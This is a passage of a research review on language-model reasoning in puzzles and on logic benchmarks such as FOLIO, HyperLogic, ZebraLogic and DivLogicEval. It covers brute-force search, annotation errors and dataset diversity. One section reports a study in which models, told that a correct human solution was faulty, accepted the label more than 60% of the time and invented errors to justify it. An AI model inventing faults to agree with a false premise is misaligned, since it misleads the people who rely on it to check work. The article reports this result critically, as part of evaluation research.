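o3 made odd choices too. One puzzle asks for a number that isn't a palindrome but whose cube is. DeepSeek-V3 tried small numbers without success and then settled on 26, although it had worked out that 26<sup>3</sup> is 17,576, which isn't a palindrome. (2201 would have worked.) o3 labeled the jump to 26 as the only creative step in the solution. By its count, human math solutions have 2.0 creative steps on average and o3's own have 1.9, but these numbers mean little if an unfounded guess can count as an insight.

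### A shortcut that o3 missed

Han and colleagues give a closer look at one of o3's solutions, to a puzzle about a six-digit number. Three of the clues, in simpler words, are:

1. The sum of all the digits equals the number formed by the last two digits.
2. The first two digits have the same sum as the last two.
3. Moving digits from the front to the back, one at a time, gives six versions of the number, including the original. If you add all six, the first and last digits of the total are the last two digits of the number, in some order.

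Across the six versions in clue 3, every digit appears once in every position, so the total is the digit sum times 111,111. If the digit sum is 23, for example, the total is 2,555,553, which starts with 2 and ends with 3. This pattern holds for any two-digit sum whose digits add up to less than 10. If they add up to 10 or more, a carry makes the first digit of the total one too big. Given clue 1, clue 3 therefore means only that the last two digits add up to less than 10.

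The human solution starts with this clue, which Han and colleagues consider by far the most informative. o3 used it last, writing out all six versions of its candidate, 416,723, and adding them up. Han and colleagues suggest that o3 leaves clues that look long and difficult until later.

The candidate counts don't support that. Of the 900,000 six-digit numbers, 10,000 satisfy clue 1, and about 19,200 satisfy clue 3. The first two clues together leave 717 numbers, and clue 3 only reduces these to 502. o3 missed a neat piece of arithmetic, but leaving the clue until last probably made little difference.

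### Do models understand the clever solutions?

A model might resort to brute force because it can't understand the clever solution. To test this, Han and colleagues had models summarize the human solutions, and they report that models used brute force more often on puzzles they summarized inadequately. The evidence is mixed, however. On math puzzles, only two of the seven models showed this pattern with the plain prompt, but six did when given hints.

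They also tested whether models could tell a good solution from a bad one. They took 14 hard puzzles that o3 had got wrong and showed six models o3's solution, labelled "your solution", next to the human one, labelled "the correct solution". The prompt asked what was wrong with o3's solution. Three models gave a valid correction more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then swapped the labels so that the prompt presented the human solution as the faulty one. Models accepted the false label more than 60% of the time and invented errors to explain it, which the paper calls "false confession". They very rarely defended the human solution.

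This result is worrying for anyone who wants a model to check proofs, but the test was small and the prompt stated as fact that the solution contained errors. Some of the "wrong" solutions may also have been acceptable. In one puzzle, the solver must make 5 from two 2s and any mathematical symbols or functions. The human solution raises .2 to the power −2, which gives 25, and takes the square root. o3 wrote the 2s side by side as 22, took the square root (about 4.69) and rounded up. The paper treats o3's answer as flawed, although rounding up is a mathematical function. When the labels were swapped, DeepSeek-V3 objected that .2 contains an implied zero, while the distilled Llama model concluded that both solutions were correct.

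### Signs of search in newer studies

Finished solutions omit much of the work, so other researchers have studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), at ETH Zurich, turn this reasoning into a graph in which each point is a claim, such as "row 2, column 3 has a tent", and arrows lead to the claims that follow from it. Their benchmark has 21 kinds of generated grid puzzle, but the main analysis covers only 85 solved examples of one kind, Tents, in which the solver places tents next to trees so that no two tents touch.

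Their efficiency measure shows how much of the reasoning concentrates on a few claims. They start with equal weight on every claim that doesn't follow from another, then pass the weight along the arrows, dividing it equally wherever a claim leads to several others. The entropy H measures how evenly the weight ends up spread over all the claims. If the reasoning has n claims and the solution itself consists of s claims, then:

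efficiency = (log n − H) / (log n − log s)

With 100 claims and a ten-claim solution, efficiency is 0 if the weight is spread evenly over all 100. It is 1 if the weight is as concentrated as an even spread over ten.

Efficiency was almost uncorrelated with the length of the reasoning (−0.05). Longer reasoning mostly contained more checking, so a long trace doesn't necessarily mean a long search. Ten failed attempts were less than half as efficient as comparable successful ones, and a smaller share of their claims contributed to the solution.

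The graphs are approximate, because language models extract the claims and arrows. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 inferences by hand and found that 151 were fully correct and most of the others were missing a premise. The measure also can't identify insight, since a direct but mechanical deduction would score well.

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, looked for signs of search in models' answers. They removed clues from 48 ZebraLogic puzzles until each had two to four solutions, then asked six open models for any valid solution. Each model strongly favored one solution per puzzle, and different models often favored the same one. When Hou and Tang reversed the order in which the puzzle listed each attribute's values, the answers shifted toward the solution that a search in the new order would reach first.

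Hou and Tang tested the idea more strictly on abstract puzzles that assign five items to five values. Before running the models, they predicted the answers of two searches, one that takes the items in name order and one that starts with the item that has the fewest options left. Constraint solvers often use the fewest-options rule, and so does a person who starts a zebra puzzle with the most restricted character. Where the predictions differed, this rule matched more answers for every model, by 26 to 45 points, but it matched fewer than half of the answers for the three main models. Hou and Tang present the rule as a way to predict answers, not as a description of what happens inside a model.

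Insight should appear as a sudden switch to a better approach. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched for such switches in more than a million reasoning traces, mostly from small models. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, math problems and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labeled about 6% of the traces as containing a change of approach. For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.6% in traces with a change and 16.4% in those without.

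That gap is misleading because nearly half of the traces came from Rush Hour, where the model changed approach most often but almost never solved anything. On math, accuracy was still lower when the model changed approach (14% compared with 33%). On crosswords, the task most like brain teasers, it was higher (20% compared with 10%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for the clue and the sampling settings. A model may also change approach because it is already stuck, so lower accuracy doesn't mean the change did harm.

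### Is search a fault?

Han and colleagues consider brute force a less sophisticated form of reasoning because it fails when there are too many possibilities. Their results fit this concern, since models did worse on logic puzzles with many possible arrangements and simple clues than on those with few arrangements and complicated clues. People rated the two groups about equally hard. Long chains of deduction could also explain the difference. GPT-5 solved only 6 of 105 puzzles on the hardest level of the ETH benchmark, although it wrote almost five times as much as on the easiest level.

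On the other hand, a complete search proves that no other answer exists, which a clever shortcut may not do. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that proofs with heavy calculation are harder to read but often more rigorous. They compared newer models' solutions to 382 competition problems, using only pairs in which both solutions were correct, so a weak model couldn't score well with an elegant wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied least on heavy calculation. Across models, most measures of style were only weakly related to accuracy, and prompting a model to change its style often made it somewhat less accurate.

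Whether search is a fault also depends on how much effort it takes. Aenugu (2026) argues in *Mathematics for and by human cognition* that looking for a new way to represent a problem is worthwhile when finding it and then solving the problem is expected to take less effort than carrying on as before. People can hold only a few things in mind and soon get bored, so they have good reason to look for a shortcut. A model that can test a thousand cases with little effort has less reason to, at least for a single puzzle. But a new representation may also make later problems easier, and a benchmark that scores each puzzle separately doesn't measure that benefit.

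Models can also go wrong by looking for a clever solution when a question has no trick. Fascendini and colleagues paired riddles with trick-free versions, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the trick-free versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8% and 91.1%, so a model can be good at finding tricks without often seeing them where there are none.

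## What changes when the text is written before the logic?

When the text comes first, someone has to translate it into logic and may get it wrong. Text-first puzzles therefore test interpretation much more than logic-first puzzles do, but their answer keys are harder to trust. In a 2026 audit of FOLIO, an earlier and partly text-first set, 42.5% of the formalizations checked were judged wrong, although far fewer of the answers were. HyperLogic, a newer Chinese set, gets its answers from two AI agents, logic solvers and a human expert. Leading models do much worse on it than on most older logic benchmarks. The evidence suggests this is mainly because its puzzles are long and leave many cases open, and less because the text came first.

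### One sentence, two formalizations

If Ann, Ben and Cal sit in a row and the clue is "Ann sits next to Ben or Cal", the number of possible seatings depends on what "or" means. In two of the six possible orders, Ann is in the middle, next to both of the others. In the other four, she is at an end, next to only one. All six orders fit the clue if "or" is inclusive (one or both), but only the four with Ann at an end fit if it is exclusive (one but not both).

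Formalization turns the sentence into one of these two conditions. A solver program will count the seatings correctly either way, but the count doesn't show which condition the writer meant. A reader might prefer the exclusive one, because the inclusive one rules nothing out and puzzle writers rarely include such clues. That argument is weaker for a set with deliberate distractors, such as HyperLogic.

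When a program generates the logic first, the puzzle's answer always matches its formula. The English may still be ambiguous, but a generator like ZebraLogic's uses a small number of sentence templates, and its builders can check each one once. In a text-first set, every puzzle has new sentences to check.

Templates make logic-first puzzles easier to formalize, but solvers still have to recover the formula from the text. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had six models write programs to solve ZebraLogic puzzles and three kinds of planning problem. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem type, the models did better when they answered directly. When a program ran but failed to produce a correct answer, the usual cause was a wrongly stated constraint.

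### FOLIO and its errors

*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) contains 487 short stories and about 1,430 conclusions. The solver must judge whether each conclusion is true, false or unknown given the story. Every sentence comes with a formula in first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements about "all" or "some" things.

In FOLIO, the text was written before the logic for only 304 of the 487 stories. People trained in logic took ideas from random Wikipedia pages, wrote these stories from scratch and then added the formulas. The other 183 stories began with the logic. A program combined simple arguments into templates such as "All M are P", and people turned the templates into realistic sentences.

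The writers used "either … or" for the exclusive meaning and plain "or", sometimes followed by "or both", for the inclusive one. Under this rule the sentence about Ann allows six seatings, but a solver has to guess the rule. The team also ran an inference program to check that the formulas led to the stated answers.

That check missed many errors. *LINC* (2023) reports faults in 22 of the 204 validation examples in an early release. In eight of those, the formulas led to a different answer from the answer key. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists further errors in the training examples.

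The audit behind the 42.5% figure came from the University of Udine in Italy. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that two reviewers, a PhD student and a research fellow, each checked half of the validation set and then cross-checked the other half. They disagreed in 9.1% of cases about whether a formalization was correct, and settled these by discussion. They judged 117 of 275 to be wrong. (An earlier abstract of the paper gives about 39%.) Some errors were typos. In one story, "Bonnie" is also spelled "bonne", which a solver would treat as a second person. Three-quarters of the errors were valid formulas with the wrong meaning.

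The 42.5% figure makes FOLIO's answers look worse than they are. Of the 275 formalizations, 73 cover a whole story of about six sentences, and one wrongly formalized sentence makes the whole story count as wrong. The error rate per sentence could be as low as 18%. The reviewers changed only 17 of the 202 answers (8.4%), and many answers were right even though the formulas beside them were wrong.

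*HyperLogic* cites the audit as evidence that correcting labels raised measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. The audit found those gains in translation, where a model turns a sentence into a formula and a program compares it with the reference formula. Google's Gemma 4, for example, rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. Brunello and colleagues didn't measure how the corrections affect scores for answering the questions. They also gave the models a corrected list of symbols for the second test, so better references may not explain the whole gain.

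FOLIO's creators don't appear to have published a reply. In a separate check, *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) found a much lower error rate, with potential errors in only 1.5% of the validation answers. However, language models repaired the formulas in this check until the formulas produced the expected answer, which tends to confirm the existing key, and 19.2% of the examples remained unresolved.

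Human-written proofs for FOLIO's conclusions have gaps too, but few outright mistakes. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked 386 of these proofs step by step, and 52.3% passed every test. Of the 230 steps that didn't follow from the premises the writer cited, 191 did follow from the full story, so the writer had usually just left out a reference. The researchers traced 21 of the remaining 39 steps to errors in human reasoning and the other 18 to errors in translation or in the dataset's annotations.

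Formulas written by a model can be wrong too. The Udine reviewers also checked 100 examples from MALLS, in which GPT-4 had written both the sentences and the formulas, and found 42 wrong. MALLS examples are nearly all single sentences, so the error rate per sentence was probably higher than FOLIO's.

### How HyperLogic gets its answers

In FOLIO, a wrong formula often did no harm because a person had also judged the answer. HyperLogic computes its answers from the formalization, so a mistake there can go straight into the key. According to *HyperLogic*, the builders worked as follows:

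1. Students who had taken logic courses wrote 228 short problems, called seeds, with one question each. The topics range from course selection to security alerts.
2. A group of AI agents made the seeds harder. One planned the changes, one rewrote the situation, one wrote new questions and one reviewed the result. They added branches, distractors, alternative names for the same person and "what if" questions, but they didn't produce an answer key. The results form the Base set.
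3. The agents made some Base puzzles harder still, for example by fixing how many statements are true or by having characters make claims about one another's honesty. These form the Hard set.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, working separately, each translated every finished puzzle into a formal model. Logic solvers then computed the answers.
5. A human logic expert, assisted by an agent, compared both translations with the text and had faulty ones corrected. The team clarified or dropped ambiguous puzzles and released a puzzle only if both corrected translations gave the same answers.

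The last stage includes two tests. To find missing rules, a checker looks at situations that the formal model allows and determines whether the text forbids any of them. To find invented rules, it removes one constraint at a time and determines whether the text permits the newly allowed situations. If a translator had read "or" as exclusive in the seating puzzle, removing the resulting constraint would allow the two seatings with Ann in the middle, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the text excludes them.

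### Results on Base and Hard

Base has 195 puzzles with 922 questions, an average of 4.7 per puzzle, and the texts average about 3,300 Chinese characters. A model gets credit for a puzzle only if it answers every question correctly. Hard has 100 puzzles with one question each and texts of about 8,700 characters. In the sandbox, the model can write and run code. The table gives average percentages over three runs.

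| Model | Seeds | Base, whole puzzles | Base, single questions | Hard, no tools | Hard, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8 | 77.6 | 92.6 | 13.7 | 40.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5 | 74.2 | 88.9 | 15.6 | 55.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6 | 57.9 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 41.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.0 | 52.5 | 82.9 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 9.3 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3 | 45.6 | 67.2 | 3.0 | 20.7 |
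| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 85.8 | 44.6 | 73.2 | 5.0 | 26.0 |

The two best models did slightly better on single Base questions than on the seeds, so their lower scores on whole puzzles come from having to get about five answers right in a row. The other five models did worse on single Base questions than on the seeds. GLM-5.3's score is low partly because of its output limit of 131,000 tokens. It reached the limit without giving a readable answer in 99 of its 585 attempts, which account for nearly a third of its failures.

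On Hard, the sandbox raised every model's score by 17 to 40 points. The researchers also offered the models the software library that the two translating agents had used. This raised five models' scores and lowered two, and the best score rose only to 57.0%.

### Are the older benchmarks saturated?

*HyperLogic* tested three models on 200 examples from each of seven older benchmarks to show that the field needed a harder test. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst models.

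| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 1.5 |
| SATBench | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 |
| FOLIO | 85.0 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 1.5 |
| LogicBench | 87.0 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 9.5 |
| DivLogicEval | 80.5 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 3.0 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.5 | 12.0 |
| HyperLogic Base | 77.6 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 32.0 |

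ZebraLogic, TruthQuest (puzzles about truth-tellers and liars) and SATBench (puzzles made from logical formulas) are clearly saturated for these models. FOLIO scores are close together but well below 100%, perhaps partly because of errors in the answer key. If 8.4% of the answers in this sample were wrong too, a perfect solver would score only about 92%, so these errors could explain about half of the missing 15 points.

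Base separates the three models far better than any of the other sets, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates its advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 are near the top and bottom of the Base ranking, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are only 3.4 points apart. Scoring by whole puzzle also widens the gap, which is 25 points on single questions. The table doesn't show that text-first sets separate models better in general, because LogicBench is logic-first and has a much larger gap than FOLIO.

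### Is formalization what makes HyperLogic hard?

The seeds are a first test of how much harder formalization makes a puzzle. They are text-first and written by people, yet all seven models scored between 84% and 90% on them. The large differences appeared only after the agents had made the puzzles longer and added cases to track. Comparison with a logic-first set of the same length would have been a much better test, but the team didn't build one.

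FOLIO offers a rough comparison, though only for old models. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 75.4% of questions correctly on the text-first stories and 53.1% on the template-based ones. When it translated the stories into formulas for a solver, it got 59.1% right on the text-first stories and 67.9% on the template-based ones. The text-first stories were harder to formalize. They were easier to answer without the solver, probably because most of their conclusions depend on one to five premises, compared with five to eight in the template-based stories.

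The errors on Base also suggest that keeping track of cases is the main difficulty. A language model sorted the wrong answers into nine types. Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors were enumeration errors, in which the model left out valid cases or included invalid ones. Misreadings of a rule or condition made up 12% to 26%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.4% of the questions wrong, and about a fifth of those errors were misreadings, so misreading led to a wrong answer on only about 1.5% of all questions.

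These categories overlap. A model that reads "or" as exclusive in the seating puzzle will list four seatings when the key has six. A judge could label this a misreading or a missed case, and the second label is more likely if the model's working doesn't explain its choice. *HyperLogic* doesn't report a human check of the labels. The two best models made fewer errors on counting and listing questions with large answers than on those with small ones, so the size of the answers wasn't their problem. Most of the other models did worse on questions with large answers.

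The sandbox results point to both causes. If search were the only obstacle, a model that could write a program should solve nearly everything, but even the best one failed on more than 40% of Hard. Some of those failures may still come from search, because most models wrote plain Python that tried possibilities one by one instead of using a solver. Accuracy also depended on the type of question. Models got only 15.3% right when they had to find a set of rules that contradict one another but become consistent if any one is dropped.

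A small choice in formalization can change a puzzle's answer. One Hard puzzle has a rule that early withdrawals must not take an account's balance below a frozen amount. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro enforced this minimum in every case and counted 55,002 possibilities, which matches the answer key. In another, it enforced the minimum only if someone had made a withdrawal, and counted 63,092. The paper marks that condition as the error, but the quoted rule mentions only withdrawals, so the second reading seems natural unless other parts of the long text exclude it.

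### Do the two translators make the same mistakes?

Using two agents from different companies guards against mistakes that only one of them makes, but helps much less when both misread the text in the same way, which happened often. When the two agents' answers agreed, the audit found that both translations needed correction 27.0% of the time and that the text was ambiguous another 14.3% of the time. Only 58.7% of the agreeing pairs were correct. A faulty translation doesn't always produce a wrong answer, so the share of wrong answers may have been smaller. Still, agreement between the agents would have been unreliable without the human expert.

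Other research suggests this is a general problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option much more often than chance would predict. The tendency is stronger between more accurate models, so using the two best available agents may make shared mistakes more likely. HyperLogic's two agents also had the same instructions and library, which may have led them to the same choices.

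Using a solver doesn't stop a model's own reasoning from influencing how it reads a puzzle, either. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 attempts by three models to turn problems, including ZebraLogic puzzles, into programs. In 85% of the attempts, the model began solving the problem before it wrote the program. The paper also examined 84 cases where the model's own answer was wrong but its program appeared to compute the answer afresh. The program produced the same wrong answer in 37 of these cases and a correct one in only about a third.

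Any misreading that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 shared and the expert missed would also favor them, because they translated the puzzles and then took the test. They lead Base by more than 16 points. They may be the strongest of the seven, and the expert's corrections reduce the risk, but a key based on translations by two other models would show whether translating the puzzles raised their scores.

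### Is HyperLogic still human-written?

AI agents wrote most of HyperLogic's final text, a larger role than models had in BrainTeaser (2023). HyperLogic is better described as a mixed set based on human ideas.

Some of the logic in the "text-first" puzzles was planned before the text was written. No complete formal model existed at that point, but the planning agent had already chosen from a list of logical structures, such as a fixed number of true statements or a circle of claims about who is lying.

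The agents also wrote for a different audience than the hobbyists on Puzzling Stack Exchange, who write puzzles for other people to enjoy. The planner is instructed to list mistakes that a model is likely to make, so the agents' puzzles target models from the start.

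## Which puzzle sets are more varied?

Human-written sets tend to be more varied than generated ones in their wording and in the knowledge they require, but there is little evidence that their logic is more varied. Which kind covers more genres depends on the sets being compared. Puzzling-Bench ranges from riddles to ciphers and recreational mathematics, but other human-written sets come from a single game or radio show, and some generated collections cover dozens of puzzle types. Many generators also get their variety by reusing sentences, exam questions or whole puzzles that people wrote.

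### Four kinds of variety

Dataset builders often claim diversity without defining it. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their creators presented as more diverse, and found that only 53% explicitly explained why diverse data was needed. Some creators also treated a larger dataset as automatically more diverse. For puzzles, "diverse" can mean at least four things:

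| Kind of variety | Common measures | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Vocabulary size, or how many phrases two puzzles share | An old puzzle with new names looks new |
| Logical structure | Number of different structures once names are ignored | Many riddles have no formal structure to compare |
| Genre | Number of categories and how evenly the puzzles fill them | The result depends on how someone drew the categories |
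| Skills and knowledge | Labels for subjects or types of thinking | People may disagree about the labels |

A puzzle's wording and logic can vary independently. Replacing the pets in a zebra puzzle with phone models changes the wording but not the logic. Deleting the word "not" from one clue may change the answer, even though the wording is almost the same.

### Counting categories

A simple count of categories is misleading when one category contains most of the puzzles. The effective number of categories corrects for this. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of puzzles in category i, the Shannon entropy is

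H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>

and the effective number is e<sup>H</sup>. A set split evenly between two categories has an effective number of 2. If 90% of the puzzles are in one of the two, it is only 1.4.

Han and colleagues sort the 236 logic puzzles in the Braingle set into 13 categories, ranging from 38 puzzles about algorithms to four about communication. The entropy is about 2.40, so the effective number of categories is about 11. ZebraLogic contains only logic grid puzzles, so its effective number is 1 if puzzles are categorized by genre. If they are categorized by grid size, the number is 25, because ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles in each of 25 sizes, and this would make it look more than twice as varied as the Braingle set.

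The measure is therefore only as reliable as the labels, even within a single set. Han and colleagues also combine their 13 categories into four broader ones, which lowers the effective number from 11 to 3.6.

Puzzling-Bench has 201 tags, but this number isn't comparable with either of the others, because about three-quarters of its puzzles have more than one tag and some tags overlap, such as "word" and "wordplay". The ten most common tags account for about half of all tags assigned. The shares that Sharma and colleagues report imply an effective number of tags between about 26 and 83, depending on how evenly the other half is spread across the remaining 191 tags.

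Some measures don't require categories. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) includes one of these, the Vendi Score, which applies the entropy formula to the similarities between items. It ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to the total number of items, when no two are at all alike. For text, the similarities often come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, with similar numbers for related meanings. But embeddings mostly reflect topic, so they could place the pet and phone versions of a zebra puzzle far apart and two puzzles that differ only by a "not" close together.

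### Wording

*DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of wording, covering the test questions of eight logic benchmarks, including its own. ReClor and LogiQA 2 consist of questions that people wrote for exams, such as the American law school admission test and the Chinese civil service exam. LogicNLI, PrOntoQA-OOD, RuleTaker and RobustLR are generated from templates.

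The last column of the table shows the KL divergence, which measures how much a set's word frequencies differ from those in a sample of Simple English Wikipedia. Identical frequencies would give 0.

| Benchmark | Source of the text | Test questions | Different words | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2 | Exams | 1,470 | 13,546 | 1.32 |
| ReClor | Exams | 1,000 | 7,785 | 1.44 |
| DivLogicEval | Human sentences in generated formulas | 900 | 6,748 | 1.87 |
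| FOLIO | Human writing, partly from templates | 227 | 1,140 | 2.77 |
| LogicNLI | Templates | 2,000 | 241 | 4.62 |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | Templates | 1,450 | 108 | 6.24 |
| RuleTaker | Templates | 100,000 | 67 | 4.29 |
| RobustLR | Templates | 120,000 | 47 | 6.28 |

The exam questions use thousands of different words, while none of the four template sets uses more than 241. Size can't explain this, since the two largest sets have the smallest vocabularies. The comparison supports the claim that human-written sets have more varied wording, although exam questions aren't quite the same as puzzles that people write for fun.

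The KL divergence is a weaker measure of variety. A thousand rewordings of one puzzle could have much the same word frequencies as Wikipedia, while a varied set of ciphers would have very different ones because of its strange strings of letters.

DivLogicEval is a generated set, and its vocabulary is nearly as large as ReClor's, so generated puzzles don't have to be repetitive in wording. However, DivLogicEval's sentences originally came from people.

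### How generators gain variety

To make a DivLogicEval question, a program combines variables such as A, B and C using three rules of implication. One rule turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". A logic solver works out which conclusions follow. The program then replaces each variable with a sentence from SNLI or MNLI, two large collections of sentence pairs. A variable that occurs more than once can get different sentences with the same or opposite meanings. GPT-3.5 helped write the connecting phrases and corrected the grammar, and people reviewed its corrections in the test set.

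The sentences in a question are usually unrelated, so common sense is little help. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 51.3% of a 40-question subset correctly, and every other model scored below 36% on the full test, where guessing would get 25%. Four graduate students, chosen for their ability to solve the same kind of problem in symbols, averaged 86.7% on 60 questions. In 2026, the three models in *HyperLogic*'s comparison scored about 80%.

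GPT-4 scored 32.2% on the questions in words but 39.1% when they were written in symbols. The varied sentences made the questions harder for it, but all of the questions still rely on the same three rules, a limitation that Chung and colleagues acknowledge.

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new story for each logical formula. A program first generates a random formula made of clauses such as "not A or B". GPT-4o then invents a setting where each variable is an independent choice, such as whether Alice plays jazz, and turns every clause into a condition. One condition might be that either Carol doesn't play rock or Bob plays jazz. The solver must decide whether all the conditions can be true together. The set has 2,100 puzzles, averaging about 21 clauses each.

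Wei and colleagues check the stories in two ways. GPT-4o compares each condition with the original clause, and a language model translates the conditions back into a formula. A solver then checks that the new formula has a solution exactly when the original does. This second check misses any mistranslation that doesn't change whether a solution exists. In a human review of 100 examples, the clauses were translated correctly 97% of the time.

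Wei and colleagues present the lack of templates as a way to increase diversity, but they don't measure the effect. The settings vary, but the prompt tells models that the scenario adds no rules, so a solver could ignore the story and work only with the conditions. Every puzzle asks the same question. In 2025, o4-mini scored 89.4% overall but only 65.0% on the hardest puzzles with no solution, where guessing would score 50%. The models in *HyperLogic*'s comparison have since reached 97% to 98% on a sample of the whole set.

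*AutoLogi* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with exam questions, which already have realistic settings and a human-designed structure. Language models turned 230 English and 123 Chinese multiple-choice questions into open-ended puzzles, such as finding a possible order for five railway stations. For each puzzle, a model wrote one program to check any proposed arrangement and another to search all possible arrangements. If the search found no valid arrangement, the model had to rewrite the programs. This step caught problems in 23% of the Chinese puzzles and 11% of the English ones.

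The checking programs can accept any valid arrangement, which is useful because some puzzles have a huge number of them. Zhu and colleagues compared the programs' results on 90 answers with the majority vote of three people. The programs were wrong on three answers, or about 3%, while GPT-4-Turbo, used as a judge, was wrong on 17.

Zhu and colleagues expanded the benchmark to 1,575 English and 883 Chinese puzzles by adding and removing constraints. The English puzzles have only 40 backgrounds, so each appears in about 39 puzzles on average. The expansion produced a wider range of difficulty but no new settings. Eight models scored between 35% and 73% on the expanded English set, and GPT-4o scored highest.

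Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate the puzzles in *PuzzleClone* from whole existing puzzles. They collected puzzles from competitions, books, blogs and older benchmarks, removed those with similar solutions, and kept 86 as seeds. They encoded each seed by hand as a specification, which lists the quantities that can vary, their limits, the possible conditions and the sentence templates. A program fills in the specification at random and computes the answer. To check each specification, they confirmed that it reproduces the original puzzle and its known answer when given the original values.

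Generating 1,000 variants of each seed and removing duplicates left 83,657 puzzles. The duplicate check compared logical settings instead of text and ignored names, so a puzzle didn't count as new just because it had new characters. This is better than comparing words, but it still counts a puzzle with seven people and the same puzzle with eight as different. The effective number of categories is at least 83 if each seed is a category, and 83,657 if each puzzle is its own category.

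When Xiong and colleagues generated 100,000 versions of one seed within narrow limits, only about 3,300 were distinct. The limits are easy to widen, but each new kind of puzzle needs its own handwritten specification. The finished test set has relatively few hard puzzles, but GPT-5 still scored far higher on it (88.7%) than GPT-4o (28.2%).

### Can programs make the puzzles that only people write?

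A program could probably generate some word puzzles. With a list of foods and a thesaurus, it could produce puzzles like the NPR one whose answer is "brisket". Puzzles that depend on an unexpected connection between facts are harder to generate.

*CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) collects such puzzles from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian quiz show in which teams of six have a minute to agree on an answer. One question is about a gift that Thomas Jefferson received in Paris, made by French craftsmen from African materials. Solvers must name its two missing parts, which someone may have removed to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic. The answer is the two kings from a chess set, but one model answered "chains and shackles".

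The researchers started with 3,789 questions and removed those that needed props or detailed knowledge of Russian culture. They translated the rest into English, and three of the researchers checked each one. Of the 2,413 questions that remained, GPT-4o classed 352 as mainly factual. The other 2,061 make up the benchmark, which has Russian and English versions.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 76.0% in English and 85.7% in Russian. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 53.5% and 68.2%. No model without extended reasoning reached 30% in either language. The higher Russian scores may come partly from memorization, and the researchers found some evidence of this for Gemini. In English, models scored 6 to 17 points lower on the creative questions than on factual questions of similar difficulty.

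GPT-4o also labeled the fields of knowledge that each question requires. The researchers merged similar labels, leaving 34 fields, with literature, history, film and languages among the most common. Most questions involve two to four fields. Two researchers relabeled 50 questions to test the labels. Agreement on fields was high, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.42 for the label "lateral thinking". Variety in knowledge therefore seems easier to measure than variety in ways of thinking.

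Ismayilzada and colleagues also built a prototype that generates similar puzzles from Wikidata, a public database of facts:

1. It picks a moderately well-known answer from a chosen field, which was literature in the trial.
2. It collects a few less obvious facts about that answer, such as awards or places of education.
3. A language model writes a literal puzzle from the facts and a second version that disguises them with metaphors or other indirect descriptions.
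4. A model tries to solve both, and the puzzle survives only if the model solves the literal version and fails the disguised one.
5. People check that the surviving puzzles are fair and unambiguous.

The researchers tried the first four steps on 100 candidates, and seven survived. They consider the human check necessary for a finished dataset but left it for later.

It isn't clear that any of the seven puzzles are good. The fourth step is meant to select puzzles that require a creative connection, but a model will also fail a puzzle whose clues are too vague or fit several people. In the published example, the answer is the German undercover journalist Günter Wallraff, and the two listed facts are prizes he won. The disguised version describes the people the prizes are named after, but it also adds an unlisted fact, that Wallraff "masks himself". Because the two versions differ in more than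 their wording, comparing them doesn't isolate the creative step.

The prototype is also narrower than the quiz show. All its puzzles ask the solver to identify something from disguised facts about it. The chess question instead requires working out why someone would remove two pieces, and a database entry on the chess set might well not include the reason. Better prompts could raise the number of puzzles that survive, but they wouldn't by themselves add new kinds of puzzle.

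### Are written sets really more varied?

Han and colleagues claim that the Braingle set is more diverse in style and complexity than earlier logic puzzle benchmarks because experts in many types of puzzle wrote it, but they don't measure the diversity of the other benchmarks. The Braingle categories do show a good range of styles. The range of difficulty is narrower because they chose only the hardest puzzles. Users' difficulty ratings for these run from about 2.3 to 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4.

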